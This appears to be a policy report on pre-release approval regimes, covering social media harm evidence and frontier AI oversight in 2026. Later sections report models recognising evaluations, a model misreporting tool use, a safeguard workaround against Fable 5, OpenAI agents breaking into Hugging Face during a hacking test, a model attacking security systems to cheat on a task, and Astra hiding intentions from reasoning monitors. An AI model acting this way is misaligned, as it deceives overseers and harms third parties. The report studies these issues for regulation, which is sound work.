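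Instagram copied Snapchat's disappearing "stories" in 2016 and introduced Reels, its answer to TikTok's short videos, in 2020. TikTok's rapid growth forced Meta to remake its apps around Reels, according to PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta*. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that Meta was not a monopolist, and found that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube now have nearly identical main features. Content from friends takes up only 17% of the time Americans spend on Facebook and 7% of the time they spend on Instagram, according to SpaceDaily. The ruling is strong evidence of competition, but it doesn't address whether any company neglected safety to compete.

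According to a summary of unsealed court filings against Meta, published by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2025), Meta's growth team had calculated by 2020 that making teenagers' accounts private by default would lose the company 1.5 million users. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) points out that the company announced in 2021 that new American users under 16 would get private accounts by default, and that it added further protections for teenagers in 2024. The forecast therefore didn't stop the change, though it may have delayed it.

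Meta also tested hiding the number of "likes" on posts. The discussion paper *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) reports that this reduced engagement and measures related to revenue, while teenagers cared less about likes and their well-being improved. Meta dropped the idea on Facebook and launched it on Instagram in May 2021 as an option that was off by default. The benefit is uncertain, however. According to a leaked company slide reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, the test had not changed overall measures of well-being.

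These documents are clearer evidence of a conflict between safety and revenue than of an effect of competition, because even a monopolist would lose advertising revenue if people used its apps less. The plaintiffs' lawyers also chose which documents to highlight.

### Why no American regulator reviewed the products

Congress has never given an agency the power to approve social media products. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but generally only once they have begun. A 1998 law requires parents' consent before a company collects data from children under 13, but it sets few rules for how an app should work.

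Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. It wouldn't prevent Congress from requiring approval before release, but for years social media companies faced no such requirement and, because of Section 230, not much liability.

The First Amendment is the larger obstacle to requiring approval before release. American courts are especially hostile to rules that require official permission before speaking. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform exercises free speech when it selects and arranges posts under its own content rules. The Court left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behavior. Requiring approval for a ranking system would therefore face a serious challenge, while rules about notifications or time limits might be easier to defend.

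### How much harm the products do

The best evidence on Facebook's early years comes from its spread from college to college. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) combined the dates on which Facebook reached 775 American colleges with a national survey of students' health. They compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just gained access with those at colleges still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move the median student to about the 53rd percentile for poor mental health. They estimated this to be around 22% of the effect of losing a job.

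Other researchers have paid people to stop using the apps. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned some of about 1,700 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Allcott and a larger team, which included Meta researchers, repeated the experiment with about 35,000 people before the 2020 election and published the results in 2025. Some participants stayed off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and the rest for one.

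| Study | Comparison | Effect on mental health or well-being (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues | Colleges with and without Facebook, 2004–2006 | 0.085 worse with Facebook |
| Allcott and colleagues (2020) | Four weeks off Facebook or normal use | 0.09 better without it |
| Allcott and colleagues (2025), Facebook | Six weeks off or one week off | 0.060 better with the longer break |
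| Allcott and colleagues (2025), Instagram | Six weeks off or one week off | 0.041 better with the longer break |

Meta obtained a similar result in 2020. People who left Facebook for a week in a company study called Project Mercury felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, according to court filings described in The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025). The filings allege that Meta then stopped the research. KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege* reports Meta's reply that the study's method was flawed.

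Skeptics can fairly object that participants know they have given up an app, and those who have read that social media is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to. Pooled results also show little effect. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 review of 27 experiments found an average effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. A 2025 review by Laura Lemahieu and colleagues, which pooled ten abstinence experiments with 4,674 participants, reached a similar conclusion. In 2023 the National Academies of Sciences concluded that the research did not show that social media changed adolescents' health across the whole population.

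But finding no significant effect in fewer than 5,000 people doesn't contradict the larger experiments, because a trial needs about 8,700 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.06. The college study avoids the problem of expectations, since few students in 2005 had heard that Facebook might harm them, but some other change might have reached the same colleges at the same time. The two methods have different weaknesses and still give similar answers, so a small average harm to adults is likely.

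Some people may experience larger effects than that average. In the 2020 election study, leaving Instagram appeared to benefit mainly women under 25, though this finding came from exploratory analysis. None of the studies in the table tested children, who are the main focus of the lawsuits.

### The lawsuits and the Meta settlement

Plaintiffs have tried to get around Section 230 by suing over design, such as endless scrolling, rather than over what other users posted. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury found on 25 March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user, one day after Meta lost a case in New Mexico. The judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July.

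On 26 August, during another trial, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta denied wrongdoing. The main terms depend on whether TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms. The table is based on the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026).

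| Term for users aged 13 to 17 | Meta alone | If the rivals agree |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour on each platform |
| Nighttime block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long the limits last | 5 years | 10 years |
| Meta's payment to the states | At least $12.2 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

Parents can lift the limits. Meta must also stop showing like counts to teenagers, five years after it made hiding them optional, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. An independent auditor will report to the states, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

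The settlement is the best evidence that competition held back safety changes. Meta will accept a stricter limit if its rivals have one too, which is how a firm in the two-firm example would behave. But Meta will also pay almost $5 billion more if the states succeed in binding its rivals. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls this extra payment a bounty and reports finding no precedent for it. A company might agree to such a payment to avoid a competitive disadvantage or to burden its competitors, and the terms fit either motive.

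The rivals may never agree, and the Daily Journal reported that the judge doubted the conditions would be met because the other companies were not parties to the case. TikTok has since settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other states follow, but Keller finds TikTok's promises weak compared with Meta's.

The payments may not do much to deter Meta either. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the company's 2025 revenue was $201 billion. Even the full $17.1 billion, spread over ten years, is less than 1% of that revenue each year. However, more cases are coming. The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit* reports more than 1,200 similar suits by school districts alone.

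Keller also warns that settlements let states obtain by private agreement what the First Amendment might stop them from requiring by law, without giving users a chance to object. Some states are also legislating. New York has issued final rules for its SAFE for Kids Act, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Meta's Historic Settlement With State Attorneys General*. The act restricts personalized feeds and overnight notifications for minors unless a parent consents.

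### Age limits and risk assessments abroad

Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect on 10 December 2025. Companies that don't take reasonable steps to keep younger children out can be fined up to A$49.5 million. Companies closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks, though some children will have found ways around the checks. The law limits who can use a product but lets companies design it as they like for older users.

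The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring approval before release. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the risks of their services every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, in France and Spain. The European Commission opened a case because TikTok had not assessed the risks first, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok paused them within days and later promised never to bring them back to the Union.

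The case is good evidence that a duty to assess risks can stop a feature when the regulator acts quickly. But TikTok didn't need permission to launch, and the Commission intervened only after people were using the app. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 also requires a new risk assessment before a significant change to a service, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Under both laws, the company writes the assessment and may then proceed unless the regulator intervenes.

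### What a reviewer could have found

When Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004, it consisted mainly of profiles. The News Feed arrived in 2006 and the "like" button in 2009. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) quotes Boasberg's remark that today's Facebook and Instagram "bear little resemblance" to their versions from the 2010s. A single approval before release would have covered a product that soon disappeared, much as the original certification of the 737 could not have covered MCAS.

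A small trial before launch would probably also have missed the harm. With 200 people using Facebook and 200 not using it, a reviewer would have had about a one-in-seven chance of detecting an effect of 0.085 standard deviations. The trial would have needed about 2,200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Even a trial that large would have tested the network when few of the participants' friends had joined.

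Staged release with required experiments would have worked much better. Facebook already expanded one college at a time, so a regulator could have made it choose the order at random and survey students at every college. Surveying 200 students at each of about 65 colleges, half with Facebook and half without, would have been enough to detect the effect that Braghieri and colleagues later found, assuming students at the same college were slightly alike (an intraclass correlation of 0.01). Facebook reached more than ten times that many colleges.

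The experiment would still have missed rare harms, effects on younger teenagers and anything caused by later features. Because its subjects were American students, it also could not have shown how people would use Facebook in Myanmar, where United Nations investigators later found that the platform had helped spread hatred of the Rohingya minority.

A reviewer might not have stopped Facebook. The average harm was small, and many people value the product. In the 2018 experiment, the typical user wanted about $100 to give it up for four weeks. That figure may overstate the benefit, because people also don't want to be the only one to leave. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that college students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college to leave together. Researchers can measure that kind of harm by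 comparing whole colleges, but not by experimenting on isolated users.

Reviewing later changes would probably have achieved more. Meta had the results of its experiment on hiding likes by 2021, and a regulator with access to them could have asked for a longer trial or required the change for teenagers. The regulator would have needed to choose how to measure harm, because a company's routine tests measure whether people click more, not whether they feel worse. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, similarly wants someone independent to measure the harm.

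An approval system for social media would have to decide which of a company's many changes need review. If it reviewed too few, harmful features would get through, and if it reviewed too many, companies already on the market could keep their existing features while new rivals waited. Staged release would reduce this disadvantage for new companies by letting them begin with some users while they collected evidence.

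## Does frontier AI meet the conditions that approval depends on?

Deciding which changes to review would be even harder for frontier AI than for social media, and models also differ from drugs in other ways. Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make approval workable for medicines. Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the condition about firms, because only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. It is furthest from meeting the condition about testing, because nobody can yet measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe.

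| Condition | A new drug | A frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | One molecule at a set dose | A model that its developer updates and other firms adapt |
| Identifiable firms | The company that files the application | A few large developers, and many firms that build on their models |
| Tests that measure the risk | Rates of known harms in trial patients | Samples of behavior, with no agreed measure of catastrophic risk |
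| Testing the regulator can observe | Registered trials that inspectors can visit | Private tests on the company's own computers |
| Development the regulator can observe | Human trials need permission, and secret sales are difficult | Large training runs are hard to hide, but later changes and internal use are easy to hide |
| A supporting industry structure | A manageable number of firms, plus doctors and insurers who control use | Few developers, but no profession that controls use |

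### A product that keeps changing

Evidence about a drug accumulates because every patient takes the same molecule. But a developer can change an AI model's behavior by training it further, and another company can connect the model to new software tools. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such changes can alter the risk and make evidence harder to pool, since an accident with one version may be weak evidence about another.

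Defining which models need approval is also difficult. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that early rules relied on the computing power used in pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and the computing power spent on each answer have since become more important. A threshold based on pre-training alone could therefore miss a dangerous model.

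According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a company that makes a medical device using AI can agree with the FDA in advance on which changes it may make and which will trigger a new review. This could work for routine updates to a frontier model, but not for abilities that the developer didn't foresee.

Firms that build on a model also make decisions that affect its risk, usually with less expertise and information than the developer. The problem is greatest when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it after training, because anyone can then copy the model, alter it and run it privately. Merck could stop selling Vioxx and Ford could recall the Pinto, but nobody can recall published weights from every computer that holds a copy. That is a reason to demand more evidence before a developer publishes weights, although publishing them also lets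 outside researchers examine a model more closely than companies usually allow.

Even an unreleased model can be dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug mostly sits on a shelf, whereas somebody could steal a model's weights.

### Harms without known probabilities

Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, and they can count how many trial patients develop it. With AI, people can list some possible harms but can't assign probabilities to them, and there may be other harms that no one has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

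Drug companies and AI developers report risk differently. Merck's VIGOR trial gave a heart attack rate for each of the two drugs it compared. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, gave a verbal grade for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 models. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low" because of recent disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity tests. That judgment may be sound, but a regulator can't weigh "low" against a model's benefits the way the FDA can weigh heart attacks against bleeding ulcers.

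Experts can also disagree about whether a model has reached a danger threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A regulator enforcing that threshold would have had to make the same judgment to decide whether a product could launch.

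AI can also harm people who never use it. A patient receives most of a drug's benefits and bears most of its risks, while someone who uses a model to plan a cyberattack harms others. Counting injuries among users would miss those victims. Drug regulators have some experience with this problem, since a few biological products can cause infections that spread to other people. But Carpenter and Ezell think AI's risks could spread so widely that a country's approval rules would depend on other countries having similar ones.

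The benefits of frontier AI are also hard to measure. The AI Now Institute observes that researchers test a drug against an agreed outcome, while makers of general-purpose AI rarely make claims specific enough to test.

### Do tests before release predict behavior in use?

Some kinds of misbehavior are common enough to count. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast them at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had a new model write a replacement. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers checked real conversations in the same way. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

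When a problem's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would become more or less common 92% of the time. OpenAI's older tests on the same kinds of prohibited content were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. But those tests use prompts chosen because they caused trouble before, so they are better suited to finding a model's worst behavior than to forecasting how often it will occur.

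Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real systems. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could make the predictions much more accurate.

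The method is much less useful for rare catastrophes. If a disastrous failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. A billion real conversations would include about 100.

A regulator would also need the company's data to get the best results. When the researchers used 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. With the public conversations, they could still predict which of two models would behave better 64% of the time.

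### Models that recognize tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the laboratory routine. An AI model might also behave differently in a test, even if nobody programmed it to.

Models can recognize tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled 98.9–100% of transcripts from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It labeled simulated conversations as tests at a rate much closer to that for real ones.

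*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. A model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. But some of the models' judgments reflected writing style, since they tended to rate transcripts written by Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use.

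Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes mixed evidence. Abdelnabi and Salem found that changing a model's internal awareness of tests shifted its safety-related behavior, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing explicit statements of awareness in models' reasoning had at most a small effect on the models' answers. Test awareness could therefore distort results, but nobody knows by how much.

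Developers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, found that in most of its safety tests, Beam mentioned being in a test about as often as it did in real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that a test that makes a model suspicious can still be representative if the same task would make it equally suspicious in real use. But many of the most dangerous tasks are ones people probably don't yet give to models, so a model given one has good reason to suspect a test.

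### Models that never leave the company

Developers use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, so a requirement that applies only at release would not address any dangers that arise before customers get the product. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and shared the model with selected outside organizations in April.

Before letting staff use the model as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer, Anthropic ran a 24-hour safety check. It included about a dozen assessments, one of which replayed a week of real coding requests. Anthropic found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and went ahead. The most concerning behavior appeared only during internal use, when Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. Anthropic thinks the check missed this behavior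 partly because long work sessions are hard to imitate and the worst actions are rare.

Anthropic adjusted the model's training in response to incidents during internal use, so the released version benefited from that use. But a regulator who first examined the model at release would have done so after those incidents had happened.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often give internal models fewer safeguards and more access, including the ability to change code or start training runs. The law on internal use is unsettled. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined more than 20 legal texts and found that most could be interpreted to cover such use. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act may apply to models that a company never releases.

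Internal use also weakens the restraint in the earlier two-firm example. Suppose skipping testing lets a firm use its model internally sooner, and this head start is worth 20. The regulator can bar the model from sale but can't take back the head start. Against a rival that tests fully, skipping now yields 80 × (1 − *q*) + 20, so testing is better only when *q* exceeds 0.75, up from 0.5. If the head start is worth more than 40, skipping is better even when the regulator catches it every time.

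A difficult approval process at release could therefore encourage companies to keep their best models to themselves. Patel argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that this incentive already exists, because preparing a public release takes work that doesn't help a company build its next model. Mills reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that some staff think their companies' unreleased models are too dangerous for the public.

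Patel discusses a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require the company to release the model publicly for at least 90 days before using it for that purpose. Patel argues that a model too untrustworthy for customers is also too untrustworthy to build its successor. This argument is persuasive about models that misbehave on their own, but less so about misuse, because a model might work reliably for its developer's staff and still design a weapon for a stranger who tricks it.

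### What earlier checkpoints would have to observe

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a checkpoint before training. Companies would at first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need approval. The regulator would examine the model's expected abilities, the company's security and its testing plans. Carpenter and Ezell add that companies that supply computing power could help detect unreported runs.

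At this checkpoint the model doesn't exist yet, so a regulator would have to rely on results from smaller or earlier models, much as drug regulators rely on animal studies before human trials. The regulator could insist on good security and a credible test plan, but it could not observe how the finished model behaves.

A checkpoint before internal use could examine the model itself. The regulator would need to know which models a company has, what each can access, which safeguards apply and how each behaves during long tasks. According to Kwon and Casper, regulators may need this information to show that a model falls under their authority, which they must do before they can demand it. Internal use may also have no clear starting date, because staff can move gradually from experimenting with a model to depending on it. Requiring approval for a specific step, such as letting a model change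 important code or start a training run, would be easier to enforce. The regulator would also need continuing incident reports, since Anthropic's short check missed the most important incidents.

Better simulations could make such a check more useful. Williams and colleagues also simulated coding work by OpenAI's staff, using about 120,000 real sessions. They showed another model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. It initially picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator more information, including the relevant code and past responses from software tools, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

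Outsiders can already see some internal models when companies agree. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR later studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method.

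In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. The arrangement shows that detailed outside review is practical, but an approval system could not depend on the company's permission.

### Could approval create the missing science?

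The AI Now Institute, drawing on work by the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, argues that drug testing became reliable partly because the FDA demanded evidence. The drug industry had been secretive, much as AI companies are now. The FDA's requirements made companies invest in research and documentation, and a field of expertise developed around them. On this view, regulators should not wait for good tests before requiring approval, because the requirement helps produce them.

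The history partly supports this argument. The 1938 law came before modern clinical trials were routine, and the FDA's control over Merck's claims encouraged the VIGOR trial. But Carpenter and Ezell emphasize that drug regulation also depended on advances in pharmacology, statistics and cancer research that the FDA did not create. The requirement and the science developed together over most of a century.

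Approval could plausibly speed up research on common AI misbehavior. A regulator could make every developer publish forecasts of misbehavior before release and compare them with what happened afterwards, as OpenAI's researchers did voluntarily. Companies with poor forecasts could face longer reviews, which would give them a reason to improve. Some of this research already happens without an approval requirement, but a company that volunteers can choose what to measure and publish.

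Progress in testing may be harder to accumulate for AI than it was for drugs. Human livers don't change from year to year, so a lesson about one medicine often helps with the next. AI models change within months, and newer ones are better at recognizing tests. Secrecy could also slow learning. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US government's review framework is unpublished. Some test questions have to stay secret so that developers can't train models on them, but other researchers can't improve methods they never see.

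The largest obstacle is that much of drug regulation developed in response to disasters such as Elixir Sulfanilamide, after which the United States could still change its laws. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst AI harms might be difficult to recover from, so regulators can't rely on learning from them. A regulator could refuse approval for inadequate evidence, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide, but her concerns pointed to studies that the company could carry out. For catastrophic AI risks, a company might not know what evidence would be enough, so it would lack the reachable target that encourages research in Henry and Ottaviani's model.

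## What US review before release has done since June 2026

The US government has delayed two major AI releases since June 2026, although no law requires companies to get its approval. It kept Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market for 18 days and held back the general release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for 13. OpenAI later delayed another model, GPT-6 Astra, on its own initiative, probably for longer.

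### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), he had planned to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The final order gives the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in the draft. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quotes Sacks as calling the cut a "game changer" because AI companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

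The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

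The 30 days are counted back from the planned release to those partners rather than to the public, so the government could see a model well over a month before ordinary customers do. That is still short compared with drug regulation, where the FDA has 60 days just to decide whether an application is complete.

Sacks is right that a 30-day review need not delay a release, provided that the government tests the model while the company is still running its own tests. But a problem found near the end leaves little time for a fix, and the order gives the government no power to hold the model back. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On paper, the order lacks both parts of an approval gate, which are mandatory submission and the power to refuse a model.

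The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary system could leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if the definition of a covered model is too narrow. The system focuses on hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at cyberattacks.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

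Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

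On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license, including those in the United States and its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury secretary. Accounts differ on how serious the flaw was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work.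 Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. It adds that Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw in one case, and that every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but its claim is specific enough for outsiders to check. If the claim is correct, removing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers, who could have used a rival's model.

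On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of security organizations and infrastructure companies. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for their research.

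The government acted three days after Fable 5 went on sale, much faster than regulators had acted over Vioxx and the 737 MAX. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it ran on servers the company could control. The Commerce Department also did not have to prove its case first, whereas the FDA would have had to do so to remove a drug. This let the department act on evidence that might not have persuaded an independent reviewer.

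### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 after the company had been briefing the government on the model for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

On 26 June, OpenAI gave around 20 companies access to GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had told the government about the partners' participation. OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

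The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced it would release the model publicly on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, cited a source who said the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

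The model went on general release on 9 July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He didn't say what the changes were, so it is hard to tell whether the review made the model safer.

### The unpublished framework and the reviews that followed

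The administration finished the voluntary framework by 3 August. It discussed the document with AI companies the next day but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026). The framework was still secret in October. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether a participating company could still share a model with foreign governments.

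GPT-6 Astra was the first big test of the finished framework. In early September Altman called the government's review a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, to selected organizations first. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the government had asked for no changes (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). Without the test results, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had already dealt with the problems or the review was undemanding.

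Less is known about the government's part in the November releases. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It had promised in June to give officials early access to models it thought advanced the frontier in areas that matter for national security, but it isn't clear whether officials got early access to these two.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after a private review that SecureBio (2026) describes in detail in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio says it received the model on 26 October, 22 days before the release, and tested whether it would help somebody evade the screening meant to stop biological misuse. With OpenAI's outer layer of filters turned off, an early version rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every time. Versions with all their safeguards on had refused throughout, so customers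 would probably have been protected without the fix, but it gave them a second layer of defense. The review is a good example of testing before release that led to a change without a government veto.

### Delays that companies chose

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company stopped internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

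OpenAI had already paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after its AI agents, during a test of their hacking skills, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later, Fortune (2026) reports. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

The extra time led to measurable changes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for the strongest version of GPT-5.6. In another test, a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. The older model tried this 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own tests, and not every result improved. OpenAI's *Safety overview*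 (2026) says that Astra was better than its predecessor at hiding its intentions from the systems that monitor its reasoning, at least when researchers told it to try.

OpenAI held back another model that month. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported on 29 September that GPT-6.1 would probably be late. Anthropic had also restricted its release of Mythos Preview in April, two months before the executive order.

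These delays were partly related to government review, but counting them as its effects would be a mistake. After June, every developer knew that the government might pull a model that worried it. OpenAI also had to repair its reputation after the Hugging Face incident and had promised in its published policy to add safeguards at the Critical level. Any of these pressures could have been enough to slow OpenAI down.

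### Is this licensing?

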